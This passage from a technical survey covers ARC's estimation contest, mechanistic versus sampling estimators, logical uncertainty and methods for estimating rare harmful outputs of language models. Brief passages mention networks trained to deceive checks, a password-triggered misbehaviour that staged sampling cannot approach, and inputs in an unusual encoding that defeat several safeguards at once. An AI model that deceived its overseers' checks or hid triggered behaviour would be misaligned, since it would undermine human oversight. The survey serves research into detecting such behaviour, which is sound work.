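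Other contestants replaced random inputs with a fixed set. Doubling the input to a ReLU network without bias terms doubles its output, so the average over input lengths can be calculated exactly and only the directions need testing. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, used a fixed set of directions that gives the correct average for every polynomial up to degree 5. This method still gets its estimate by running the network.

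Some contestants improved the methods that avoid running the network. *Characterizing a systematic scale bias in the Gaussian-closure estimator* found that covariance propagation consistently overestimates the final averages at 32 layers. Multiplying them by 0.992, a factor nobody has derived from theory, cut the mean squared error to about a third. *Phase 1 write-up: Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* added calibrated corrections along the chain of layers. In *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, which lists Claude Opus 5 as a co-author, Pepper (2026) trained a program to carry means, covariances and some third-order information through all 32 layers.

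| Published Phase 1 method | Runs the network on inputs? | Score (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance propagation | No | 66.2 |
| The same, multiplied by 0.992 | No | 24.5 |
| Learned propagation (Pepper) | No | 19.5 |
| Propagation with calibrated corrections | No | 17.7 |
| Plain sampling (reference) | Yes | 6.5 |
| Sampling with paired, adjusted inputs | Yes | 2.9 |
| Fixed directions (skye_nygaard) | Yes | 1.6 |
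| Fixed directions with a calculated correction (Team Puffi) | Yes | 0.9 |

Small differences in the table mean little, because AIcrowd changed during the round how it counted arithmetic. The calibrated entry, for example, scored 10.0 before the change. But that score is also worse than plain sampling's, and no published method that only propagated cumulants came close to the best sampling methods.

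### Why depth favoured sampling

At width 256, covariance propagation was roughly as accurate as plain runs of the network using the same amount of arithmetic. It takes about as much arithmetic as 512 forward passes. In the tests reported in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, its mean squared error was about seven times that of 5,000 plain runs, so around 700 runs would have matched it. A separate experiment by the participant jamesrahenry, described in *A technique census of Phase 1*, also found the two methods about even at width 256 and depth 32.

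The budget, however, allows about 65,000 runs. Sampling keeps getting more accurate with more computation, while covariance propagation gives a single estimate that extra computation doesn't improve. The natural way to use the rest of the budget is to track higher orders, but this worked poorly at 32 layers. Another participant, hyojun_kwon, found that the advantage of the organisers' order-3 algorithm over sampling fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32. The order-4 algorithm ran out of memory.

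Estimation is difficult partly because errors build up. AIcrowd notes in its *problem setup* that correlations between units accumulate from layer to layer, which undermines any method that ignores them. According to hyojun_kwon, even when a method includes the correlations, a small error in the estimated means passes to the next layer at almost full size, so the errors of 32 layers add up. In another participant's test, using the true means with the calculated variances gave a mean squared error of $1.4 \times 10^{-6}$, while using the true variances with the calculated means gave $7.1 \times 10^{-5}$, about 50 times as much.

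The errors are also hard to remove one at a time because they partly cancel, as they do in the small network. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes three attempts to replace the first-term covariance formula with something more accurate. None improved the estimates, and the exact formula gave the worst result. In one experiment in the census, putting the true variances into a finely tuned method made its answers 8.5 times worse.

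Calculated moments were still useful for correcting a sampling estimate. Team Puffi calculated the average outputs of the units in the ninth layer and compared them with the averages from its runs. The difference shows roughly how unrepresentative the sampled inputs were, and the team used it to correct the estimate for the last layer. The correction cut the mean squared error by 17.6% over 50 networks, although it made the estimate worse for 16 of them.

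### The unexplained leader and Phase 2

Nobody published the methods at the top of the Phase 1 leaderboard. Two entries had errors so small that no published technique could account for them, and both had disappeared by mid-August, when AIcrowd rescored the entries. The new leading entry scored $0.18 \times 10^{-7}$, about five times better than Team Puffi's. Its author had not explained the method by then, so it could be a better way of sampling, a better way of calculating from the weights, or both.

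These are all public scores, which do not decide the prizes. In the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a contestant asked whether entries could be fitted to the public set. The contestant pointed to an entry that used a varying amount of computation on the public networks but a constant amount on the private ones. According to the reply, every entry also ran on 50 private networks, so the organisers can compare its results on the two sets. When Phase 2 opened, AIcrowd was still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries privately and had not announced winners.

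For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower, with the stated aim of making cumulant methods more competitive. The ratio of depth to width fell from 1/8 to 1/64. If Wu and colleagues' conjecture is right, this lowers the upper limit on the relative error 64-fold at order 2 and 512-fold at order 3, while the budget still allows almost the same number of sampling runs. jamesrahenry's experiment also suggests that greater width favors calculation over sampling. At width 64, sampling overtook the calculated estimates at some depth below 24 layers, but at width 1,024 it did not until at least 48 layers.

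Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026, and a forum participant said the winners would be announced on 15 November. The official Phase 2 ranking is a much better test of cumulant methods than the Phase 1 write-ups, but if these methods win at 16 layers and width 1,024, that would not show that they work well at 32 layers and width 256.

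## Updating on runs, partial calculations and arguments

People usually know more about a network than an estimate calculated from its weights. They may also have run it on some inputs, finished part of a calculation or read a proof. What they learned might be evidence about facts nobody has computed. The ordinary way to update on evidence is conditioning, which discards the possibilities that the evidence rules out and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This requires knowing which possibilities the evidence rules out, and someone who is logically uncertain often doesn't know that.

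### A hundred runs that all return 1

Neyman and colleagues describe a network that takes $n$ bits as input. A rough calculation from the weights gives an estimate of 0 for its average output but no other information about its structure. Someone then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. What should they now estimate for the average over all $2^n$ inputs?

Sampling gives an estimate of 1, the average of the 100 runs. Neyman and colleagues want a mechanistic estimator to give $100/2^n$ instead, using the observed value for the 100 inputs it has checked and keeping its old estimate of 0 for all the others. That is about 0.0001 for $n = 20$ and 0.78 for $n = 7$, where there are only 128 inputs.

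The sampling answer is well supported if the 100 inputs were independent random draws made after the weights were final. If a network returns 1 on a share $p$ of its inputs, the probability of 100 ones in a row is $p^{100}$, which is below 5% when $p$ is 0.97 or less. This holds for every network, even one an adversary built to mislead, as long as the adversary couldn't predict the draws.

The guarantee holds only if the inputs are drawn at random. Suppose $n = 20$ and someone tries the numbers 0 to 99 in binary. These inputs all begin with 13 zeros. A network that returns 1 when the first bit is 0 and −1 when it is 1 would return 1 on all 100, but its average over all inputs is 0.

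$100/2^n$ is hard to defend as a statement of what a person should believe after 100 random runs. Suppose the outputs can only be 1 or −1, and someone is almost sure that they are like independent tosses of a fair coin, giving only one chance in $10^{20}$ that the network always returns 1. Fair coins would produce 100 ones in a row about once in $10^{30}$ attempts, so if all 100 runs return 1, the odds become about $10^{10}$ to 1 that the network always does. Only someone who gave zero probability to an unnoticed pattern could ignore the runs.

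Neyman and colleagues accept that a network which always returns 1 must do so for a reason, and they expect a short explanation to exist. They object that sampling lets us infer that there is a reason without finding out what it is. Their estimator is allowed to output 1 only after someone supplies the explanation. Its output is best read as what the known reasons imply, which can differ from what a sensible person would bet.

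### What "mechanistic" forbids

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but ARC's Mike Winer gives a working rule, which is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. The rule also applies to a network's parts. If a neuron in layer 6 and a neuron in layer 8 are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, the estimator may not assume that they are correlated in general, even if the samples came from a calculated model of the values in layer 4.

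Under this rule, an estimator may choose at random which inputs to examine, as long as it doesn't assume that the rest are similar.

The rule is this strict because training may have shaped a network to pass people's checks. Winer also wants to break a network into pieces that can't combine to produce deception. A single neuron is too simple to produce it, but interactions between neurons could, so examining neurons one at a time is not enough, and the pieces also have to be independent of one another. Many of ARC's algorithms therefore build an estimate from terms that, as far as anyone can tell, are uncorrelated.

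The rule also limits the damage from selected evidence. Someone who wants to mislead can search for 100 inputs that produce an output of 1 and present them as typical. A person who averages those outputs will estimate 1, while the mechanistic estimate changes by only $100/2^n$.

This protection has a price, which the small network shows clearly. The calculation from its covariances gave a 0.039 probability that $y$ exceeds 1, and the true value is 0.050, so the error is 0.011. The standard error of a sampling estimate from $N$ runs is

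$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{N}},$$

which equals 0.011 when $N$ is about 390. With many more runs than that, sampling is typically more accurate than the calculation. But the inputs come from a continuous distribution, in which any finite set of points has probability zero. Under the mechanistic rule, even a million runs would leave the estimate at 0.039. Changing it takes a reason, such as the fact that $y$ is exactly 0 for 35% of inputs, which raises the estimate to 0.051.

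### The matching sampling principle

According to ARC's matching sampling principle, an estimator can follow this rule and still do as well as sampling. Neyman and colleagues split the input into a context $c$ and a remainder $x$. Each question fixes $c$ and is about an average over $x$. For a language model, $c$ might be a prompt and $x$ the random seed.

The principle says that every architecture $M$ has an estimator $G$ with the following property. For any weights $\theta$, there is an explanation $\pi$, at most a constant times as long as $\theta$, with which $G$ meets three conditions at every tolerance $\varepsilon$:

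1. It takes at most a constant times as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network.
2. Its mean squared error over random contexts is no larger than that of $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

3. It is mechanistic.

Neyman and colleagues' first version required only one average per network, so the explanation could contain the answer and the estimator could copy it. Adding contexts prevents this: with a context of 100 bits there are about $10^{30}$ averages, far too many to list. The error condition applies on average over contexts, because a single context might encode a program that no explanation written in advance could account for.

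The argument for the principle is that a surprising average must have a cause. If a simple calculation gives an average output of 0.5 for a circuit with 100 input bits, but the true average is 0.49, the gap is too large to be chance, because the average is taken over $2^{100}$ inputs. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect this gap. The remaining question is what a mechanistic estimator could do in the time those runs take.

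Several gates may share an input, as the small network's hidden units share $x_1$. If the explanation includes this fact, the estimator can correct its answer without running the circuit. Or only 10 of the 100 bits may affect the output, and the circuit may by chance return 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Then the explanation only has to list the 10 bits, and the estimator can check all the combinations.

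If there is time for only 512 checks, the estimator assumes that the unchecked combinations are split evenly. If the 1,024 outputs are like independent coin tosses, its typical error is about 0.011, compared with 0.022 for 512 random runs. Because this improvement is modest, the general principle is only that an estimator can match sampling, not that it can beat it by a wide margin. Neyman and colleagues expect much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure to explain.

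The principle doesn't require the estimator to check that the explanation is true. Neyman and colleagues defend this with the example of a training process that tries many random networks and keeps the one whose average is furthest from one half. Someone who watched the process can report that the network is unusual, but may have no short way to prove it. A version with checkable explanations would multiply the estimator's allowed time by the length of $\theta$. In the main version, the explanation also only has to exist, while a stronger version requires an algorithm that finds it in about the time training took.

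### What would refute it

The evidence so far comes mostly from random objects. Neyman and colleagues report a competitive algorithm for the probability that a random input lies on the positive side of every plane in a set of random planes through the origin. (The 35% of inputs that leave both of the small network's units inactive are a case with two planes.) They also report success with random logical formulas, but had no general solution for planes drawn from an arbitrary Gaussian distribution. The proofs for wide random networks cover only a fixed depth.

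The principle would also have to hold against refined sampling methods, because we can treat such a method as an architecture with its random numbers as the input $x$. If the method is right on average, the principle implies that some mechanistic estimator is about as fast and no less accurate. The success of refined sampling in ARC's contest at 32 layers is therefore evidence against the principle. The evidence is weak because a good estimator could exist that no one in the contest had tried.

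To refute the principle, someone would have to define "mechanistic" precisely, which ARC has not done, and find an architecture for which no mechanistic estimator can match sampling, even with the best short explanation. A natural place to look is an architecture that can run any computer program for up to a million steps. Neyman and colleagues argue that a solution for such an architecture would give a solution for all the others, so if the principle fails for any architecture, it should fail for this one.

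Wu and colleagues point out that, if the conjecture is true, someone who knows how two chess networks were trained could estimate how often one beats the other by reasoning about strategy, without having them play. Winer concedes that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into an explanation, and writes that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

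### Treating a known function as unknown

Bayesian quadrature is another statistical method for learning from runs, and it uses the positions of the inputs as well as the outputs. It estimates an average by putting a probability distribution over functions and conditioning on the values computed so far. It belongs to probabilistic numerics, a field that treats numerical tasks such as integration as inference problems. Persi Diaconis explained the idea in *Bayesian Numerical Analysis* (1988), where he asked what it means to know a function if you have its formula but can't tell from it what the integral is.

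The usual distribution is a Gaussian process, the kind of random function that wide random networks approach. Suppose it has mean 0 and covariance $k(x, x')$, and we have computed the outputs $f = (f_1, \ldots, f_N)$ at the points $x_1, \ldots, x_N$. Let $K$ be the matrix of covariances between those points, and let $q_i$ be the average of $k(x, x_i)$ over the input distribution. The average output then has a Gaussian distribution with

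$$\text{mean} = q^\top K^{-1} f, \qquad \text{variance} = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] - q^\top K^{-1} q,$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from the input distribution.

For example, we can fix $x_2$ at −1 in the small network and draw $x_1$ uniformly from 0 to 2. Runs at $x_1 = 0$, 1 and 2 give outputs of 0, 1 and 1.6. We can model the output as Brownian motion, a random path whose changes over separate stretches are independent Gaussians with variance proportional to the length of the stretch. The best guess between neighboring runs is then a straight line, which gives an estimated average output of 0.90. If we estimate the variance per unit length from the two observed changes, the standard deviation of the average is 0.17. The true average is 0.933.

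The plain average of the three outputs is 0.867, because it weights the two end runs and the middle run equally. Anthony O'Hagan objected to Monte Carlo's equal weighting in *Monte Carlo is Fundamentally Unsound* (1987). If the same input comes up twice, Monte Carlo counts its output twice, although the second run adds no information.

A Gaussian process also gives probabilities for the output at a single input. The random-network calculation gave a 36% probability that $y$ exceeds 1/3 at (1.3, 0.2). Suppose someone runs the network at (2, 0) and gets 0.8. The two inputs point in nearly the same direction, so under that model their outputs have a correlation of 0.99. After conditioning on the run, the expected output at (1.3, 0.2) rises to 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The probability that it exceeds 1/3 rises to 91%. The run doesn't change the prediction at (−2, 0), because any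 hidden unit that is active at (2, 0) is inactive there.

This method specifies how a computed output should change credence in an uncomputed one, based on the covariance between them. It avoids logical omniscience by leaving the weights out of the probability model. The person knows the formula but reasons as if they knew only some general features of the function, such as its smoothness.

However, the stated uncertainty depends heavily on those assumed features. In the Brownian example, the standard deviation of 0.17 is about five times the actual error of 0.033, because Brownian paths are jagged and the network's output is piecewise linear. Someone who reads the weights can see that the slope changes only at $x_1 = 4/3$, and can then calculate the average exactly from runs at 0, 4/3 and 2. With many input dimensions, it is also hard to place enough points near all the inputs that matter.

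For a random network, the covariance follows from how the weights were drawn. Using the same covariance for a trained network means assuming that unseen outputs resemble those already seen on nearby inputs, which ARC's rule forbids.

### Conditioning on a proved fact

Sometimes the new information is a logical relation. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for a long-known anomaly in the orbit of Mercury. Physicists took this as strong support for the theory, but standard Bayesian updating can't explain why. The anomaly already had a probability of about 1, so conditioning on it barely changes the theory's probability. The standard account also assumes logical omniscience, so physicists would have known what the theory implied as soon as it was stated.

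Daniel Garber proposed a solution in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983). What Einstein learned, on this account, was that the hypothesis $H$ entails the evidence $E$. Garber adds the sentence "$H$ entails $E$" to the language as a basic unit with no internal structure. Its credence can then lie strictly between 0 and 1, and a person can condition on it when they find the derivation. To give the new sentence some of its intended meaning, Garber requires that

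$$P(E \mid H \text{ and "}H\text{ entails }E\text{"}) = 1.$$

Garber proved that credences can satisfy this requirement, obey the probability axioms and still leave such entailments uncertain. The reasoner remains omniscient about simple combinations of sentences with "and", "or" and "not".

In the small network, $H$ would be the weights and the input (1.3, 0.2), and $E$ would be the output "yes", meaning that $y$ exceeds 1/3. Someone could assign 20% credence to "$H$ entails $E$", then do the arithmetic, condition on the result and become certain that the output is "yes". This describes the update correctly but doesn't constrain the initial credence, and neither does the rule that requires certainty only about proved theorems.

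Partial calculations make the gap more obvious. Learning that the first hidden sum is 1.3 should change the probability that the network will output yes. But in Garber's scheme, "the first sum is 1.3" is just another sentence, with no connection to the entailment unless the person's credences already include one.

### Probabilities for every sentence

A more ambitious approach assigns credences to all the sentences of a formal language at once, so that the logical relations between sentences determine how their credences are connected. Haim Gaifman studied such assignments in *Concerning Measures in First Order Calculi* (1964). He also required the probability that every object has a property to be the limit of the probabilities that all the objects in longer and longer finite lists have it.

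Abram Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) builds a coherent distribution from a process that draws sentences at random, favouring short ones, and adds each to a growing theory unless it contradicts what is already there. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the theory. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2013), Marcus Hutter and colleagues showed that a distribution over the sentences of a richer logic can satisfy Gaifman's condition while making it possible to learn general laws from their instances.

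No program can compute these distributions exactly. Demski and Garrabrant explain that Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out any computable distribution that is consistent with a sufficiently rich theory. A computable starting distribution therefore contains no fully correct hypothesis, so conditioning on one theorem after another can make the credences swing.

Simple arithmetic shows how true theorems can do this. Let $A$ be "the network outputs yes at (1.3, 0.2)", with a credence of 20%. Let $B$ be a true statement about some digit of π that the person hasn't checked. They give it 50% and treat it as unrelated to $A$. Because $B$ is true, "if $A$ then $B$" is a theorem whatever the network does. Conditioning on it removes the possibility that $A$ is true and $B$ false, which had a probability of 10%. The credence in $A$ becomes

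$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 11\%.$$

Another theorem of this kind, with a different digit, lowers the credence in $A$ to 6%. Raising it is just as easy. If $C$ is a false statement about a digit, then "if $C$ then $A$" is a theorem, and conditioning on it removes half of the cases in which $A$ is false. Three such theorems raise the credence from 20% to 67%.

All these theorems are true, and none contains any information about the network. A proof of $B$ would undo the effect of "if $A$ then $B$", so someone who wants to mislead proves only the conditional. Conditioning on a fixed set of theorems gives the same result in any order, but there are always more theorems to prove, and whoever chooses the next one can keep the credence moving up and down forever.

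The mistake is to ignore how the theorem was chosen. A prover who picks true statements about digits without regard to the network would present "if $A$ then $B$" whether or not $A$ were true, so hearing it is no evidence about $A$. Sam Eisenstat designed a set of initial credences around this idea, and Demski described them in 2018. Eisenstat's approach treats each theorem as a message from a random process that announces truths, and conditions on the announcement. Logical induction instead stops the swings by setting prices that no fast trading strategy can exploit.

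### Revising an estimate when an argument arrives

Most arguments that people give about networks are not proofs. ARC uses the term "heuristic estimator" for a procedure that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess of the quantity. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) write the estimate of $Y$ given the arguments $\Pi$ as $G(Y \mid \Pi)$ in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. The estimator doesn't look for arguments itself, just as a proof checker doesn't look for proofs.

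One example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \ldots, \sqrt{120}$. Before any calculation, each digit has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 90. Calculating the digit for $\sqrt{101}$ gives 5, which raises the estimate to $5 + 19 \times 4.5 = 90.5$. The next digit is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate is the true sum, 78.

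An argument can also narrow down a digit without determining it. Someone who has shown only that $\sqrt{101}$ lies between 10.049875 and 10.049879 knows that its sixth digit is 5, 6, 7 or 8. The expected digit is then 6.5 and the estimate for the sum is 92, which is further from the truth than 90, though the reasoning is sound. Christiano and colleagues warned in 2022 that no estimator will improve with every valid argument.

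A run of one network can serve as an argument about what another will output. Suppose people trust a slow network and have a fast one that gives similar outputs on the training inputs. On an unfamiliar input, they could run the fast network and hope the two still agree. The proposal in the 2024 paper is to give the estimator an explanation of why the networks agree on the training inputs, along with every intermediate value from the fast network's run, and have it estimate the slow network's output. If the explanation doesn't apply to the new input, the estimate can differ from the fast network's answer.

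### Can an estimator foresee its own mistakes?

A Bayesian's current estimate equals the average of the estimates they expect to have after learning more. If they could foresee a rise, they would raise the estimate now. The 2024 paper proposes that an estimator that updates on arguments should likewise be unable to predict its own errors.

The small network provides an example of a violation. Assuming that its two hidden units are independent gives a probability of 0.113 that $y$ exceeds 1. But anyone who notices that both units depend on $x_1$ with positive weights can predict that the estimate will fall before calculating a covariance. They therefore shouldn't report 0.113 as their best guess.

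The simplest formal version is iterated estimation. For any set of arguments $\Pi$ and any smaller set $\Pi'$ taken from it,

$$G\big(G(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi'\big) = G(Y \mid \Pi').$$

For example, the estimate after the first square root is 90.5, and the estimator's guess at what its estimate will be after the second square root should also be 90.5.

A related condition, error orthogonality, says that no estimate the reasoner already has should help to predict the error in another. For sets $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ that are both part of $\Pi$,

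$$G\Big(\big(Y - G(Y \mid \Pi)\big)\cdot G(X \mid \Pi_1) \;\Big|\; \Pi_2\Big) = 0.$$

If this product were expected to be positive, adding a small multiple of the estimate of $X$ would improve the estimate of $Y$.

Both conditions are appealing, but they don't help much in building an estimator. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* on the paper explains that an estimator might satisfy them "by fiat". It could check whether a question is about its own future estimate and, if so, return its present one. Satisfying the conditions this way would show nothing about how it handles arguments in general. The conditions also give little guidance on simple cases, because even the simplest equation they imply contains the estimator's own code.

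### Testing estimates against a population

The 2024 paper therefore tries an objective test, called accuracy. Choose a distribution of problems and a predictor $X$, which is some easily computed number for each problem. An estimate $f(Y)$ is $X$-accurate if its error is uncorrelated with $X$ in the sense that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(Y))\,X\big] = 0.$$

This is true exactly when adding a multiple of $X$ to the estimate can't reduce its mean squared error. Suppose $Y = 2c_1 + 3c_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate $3c_2$ is right on average, but it is not $c_1$-accurate, because its error is $2c_1$. Adding $2c_1$ to the estimate gives $Y$ exactly.

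Linear regression produces estimates that pass this test and is a natural way to combine a calculation with runs. Suppose 22 of 390 runs of the small network give a $y$ above 1. The sampling estimate is 0.056 and the covariance estimate is 0.039. If both methods are typically off by 0.011 and their errors are unrelated, the best combination is the plain average, 0.048. But finding the covariance method's typical error requires testing it on many similar networks, and someone has to choose which networks count as similar.

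Two test problems persuaded the researchers to give up on accuracy. The first was to estimate the expected product of $n$ Gaussian variables with mean 0. For four variables, the answer is

$$C_{12}C_{34} + C_{13}C_{24} + C_{14}C_{23},$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the covariance of variables $i$ and $j$. In general there is one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs. For 20 variables, that makes 654,729,075 terms. Some large groups of terms are easy to add up, so each group gives a partial estimate. But the researchers proved that finding the right regression weights for combining even two such estimates is #P-hard. They don't know whether an efficient method can combine them approximately in every case.

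The other problem was the permanent of a square grid of numbers, which is the sum of all products that use one entry from each row, with no two from the same column. Presuming independence in different ways gives three quick estimates, based on the row sums, the column sums and the total of all entries. For the grid with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is $1 \times 4 + 2 \times 3 = 10$, and the three estimates are 10.5, 12 and 12.5.

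Regression combines the three accurately over grids of random Gaussian numbers, but it can give a negative answer for a grid with no negative entries, whose permanent can't be negative. This happens for a three-by-three grid that contains a single 1 and eight zeros. A more natural combination multiplies the row and column estimates and divides by the total estimate. For the two-by-two grid, it gives

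$$\frac{10.5 \times 12}{12.5} = 10.08.$$

This combination never turns negative on such grids, but it fails the accuracy test. The test would thus rule out a sensible way of combining arguments and allow an odd one. The researchers also disliked having to choose a distribution of problems, because they wanted an estimate that depends only on the arguments considered.

### Which principles survive

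In its update, the Alignment Research Center names two principles that it says "have stood the test of time". Linearity means that the estimate of a sum must equal the sum of the estimates, and that multiplying a quantity by a constant must multiply its estimate by the same constant. Respect for proofs means that a proof that a quantity can't be negative can be turned into an argument after which the estimate is never negative, whatever other arguments arrive.

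For the small network, a short proof shows that $y$ never exceeds 1 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. If the inputs are uniform on that square and we treat $y$ as a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance, we estimate a probability of about 0.1% that $y$ exceeds 1. An estimator that respects proofs has to lower this estimate to exactly 0 once it receives the proof.

The two principles are not enough to single out a reasonable estimator. For logical circuits, an algorithm can satisfy both by listing the constraints they impose and solving them with linear programming, but its estimates change when someone adds an uninformative argument. Christiano and colleagues had proposed in 2022 that adding irrelevant arguments, or repeating or reordering arguments, should not change an estimate. They knew of no estimator that met these requirements together with linearity, respect for proofs,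 correct values for constants and the presumption of independence.

Selective arguments remain a problem too. Suppose $Y$ is a sum of many terms, and an argument correctly calculates all the positive terms and none of the negative ones. The 2024 paper leaves open whether the estimator should accept the inflated total or have to detect the selection. One suggestion is to penalise an argument for every calculation it contains, which would favour short explanations over long lists of convenient results. This would help people search for good arguments, but a bad one could still distort the estimate.

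The researchers still believe that a good estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, but they have no formal version of this that satisfies them. ARC has since started comparing its methods with sampling. Neyman and colleagues write that ARC previously had no particular benchmark for deciding when an estimate was good enough.

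## Estimating the probability of rare outputs

A harmful reply that occurs once in a million prompts will occur about a thousand times in a billion. A developer may have only a few thousand test runs, which is too few for plain Monte Carlo sampling to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a trillion, so researchers have tried several other methods.

### The rule of three

Suppose we run a network on $N$ independent random inputs and a particular output never appears. If its probability is $p$, the chance of this is

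$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

If an output has probability $p$, the chance that it never appears in $N$ independent samples is about $e^{-pN}$, which falls to 5% when $pN = \ln 20 \approx 3$. An output with probability above $3/N$ therefore has a more than 95% chance of appearing at least once. When the output has not appeared, statisticians use $3/N$ as a 95% upper bound on $p$ and call this the rule of three.

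*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which tests language models on mathematics problems they almost always solve, gives an upper bound of 5.3 failures in a million for models that have no failures in an evaluation of size one million. This bound uses the same formula with a stricter 0.5% in place of 5%, since $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, and showing it with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 runs without a failure.

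If an output's probability is below $1/N$, $N$ runs provide almost no information about how far below it is. In 10,000 runs, an output with a probability of one in a million has a 99% chance of never appearing, and one with a probability of one in a trillion will practically never appear. If someone thought the two probabilities equally likely, 10,000 runs without the output would raise their credence in the lower one from 50% to only 50.25%.

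More realistic prompts don't remove this limit. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a test in which a new model writes the next reply in conversations that users had with earlier models. The developer can use these replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave, and compare the forecast with its behaviour after release. But Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, point out that this test also loses resolution when a behaviour is rare enough.

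When the small network is given Gaussian inputs, $y$ exceeds 4 about once in 15 million runs. A million runs would usually include no such output, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound 46 times the true probability.

### Multiplying separate probabilities

Suppose a disaster requires three safeguards to fail on the same input, and each fails once in a million. If the failures are independent, the probability of the disaster is

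$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

A million runs for each safeguard, or 3 million in total, are enough to estimate the three factors roughly. Observing the disaster itself would take about $10^{18}$ runs, or 30,000 years at a million runs per second.

The estimate of $10^{-18}$ is accurate only if the failures are almost perfectly independent. Suppose one input in a billion contains something that defeats all three safeguards, such as text in an unusual encoding. Each safeguard's failure rate rises only from 1.000 to 1.001 per million, which would take around a trillion runs to notice, and the correlation between any two failures is only 0.001. But the disaster now happens once in a billion inputs, so the estimate is a billion times too low.

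A better test is to try the second safeguard only on inputs that defeat the first. The second safeguard would fail on about 1 in 1,000 of these, rather than 1 in a million.

### Approaching a rare output in stages

Conditional probabilities can be multiplied without assuming independence. In the small network, $y$ can exceed 4 only if it also exceeds 1, 2 and 3. It exceeds 1 for 5.02% of inputs. Of those inputs, 4.43% give a $y$ above 2. Of those, 1.12% give a $y$ above 3, and of those, 0.264% give a $y$ above 4. Multiplying the four percentages gives a probability of 1 in 15 million that $y$ exceeds 4.

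If we could draw inputs independently at each stage, about 50,000 runs would give 100 successes at every stage. Plain sampling would need 1.5 billion runs to see $y$ exceed 4 100 times. In practice, we start each stage from inputs that passed the previous one, change them slightly at random, and accept or reject the changes so that the results follow the original input distribution within that stage. The new inputs resemble the old ones, so they provide less information than independent draws.

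Eshra and colleagues used this method to estimate how often language models write extremely long replies. A fixed procedure turns 200 Gaussian random numbers into a prompt of 40 tokens. They ran 1,000 prompts, used the tenth with the longest replies to start the next set, and repeated this. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cut-off rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then to 8,118. About a third of the fourth set reached 20,000 tokens, which gives

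$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.335 \approx 0.0003.$$

This took 3,700 runs, and plain sampling would have found about one such reply in that many. The estimate for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting was 1.3%.

In four cases with open models, the method's average estimate agreed with plain sampling. Eshra and colleagues don't claim accuracy for probabilities much lower than the ones in those cases. The results also depend heavily on the artificial prompts. The procedure uses the vocabulary of a chosen language model, and changing that model moved the estimate for one Nvidia model from 54.5% to 0.93%. The researchers therefore offer these figures for comparing models, not for predicting how often users will see the behaviour.

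Estimating the probability of a rare output in stages requires a measure that rises gradually as outputs get closer to the rare one. If the rare output is a reply of 20,000 tokens, length is a good measure, because a reply of 8,000 tokens is partway there. If a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains an exact password, there may be no intermediate stage.

### Sampling where the rare output is common

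Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, $q$, that makes the rare output more common, and then corrects for the change. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of input $x$, the probability of the output is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\cdot[\text{the output occurs}]\right],$$

where the last bracket is 1 if the output occurs and 0 if it doesn't.

For the small network, we can centre the Gaussian inputs on (4, −3), the most probable input at which $y$ reaches 4. About a third of the draws then give a $y$ above 4, and each has only a tiny weight in the estimate. With 10,000 runs, the estimate is typically within 4% of the truth. Plain sampling would need about 10 billion runs to be as precise.

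This works because we know which region of inputs produces the rare output. Suppose we wanted the probability that $y$ is either above 4 or below −4. By symmetry, it is twice the probability that $y$ is above 4, and the inputs that give a $y$ below −4 lie mostly near (0, 5). Draws centred on (4, −3) would almost never reach those inputs, so the estimate would be about half the true value, and we could not detect the error from the 10,000 results.

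### A test on small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares importance sampling with methods that extrapolate from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The models have one, two or four layers and always choose the highest-scoring next token. The inputs come from eight distributions, such as random English words or pieces of Python code, with each token drawn independently.

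The researchers first ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution to measure how often each next token appeared. They then chose up to 256 tokens with frequencies between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and gave each of four methods about 65,000 runs to estimate them:

- **Independent token gradient importance sampling** makes input tokens more common if they tend to raise the target token's score. It still draws each input token independently.
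- **Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling** moves through possible inputs by changing one token at a time, favouring inputs that give the target a high score. It can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.
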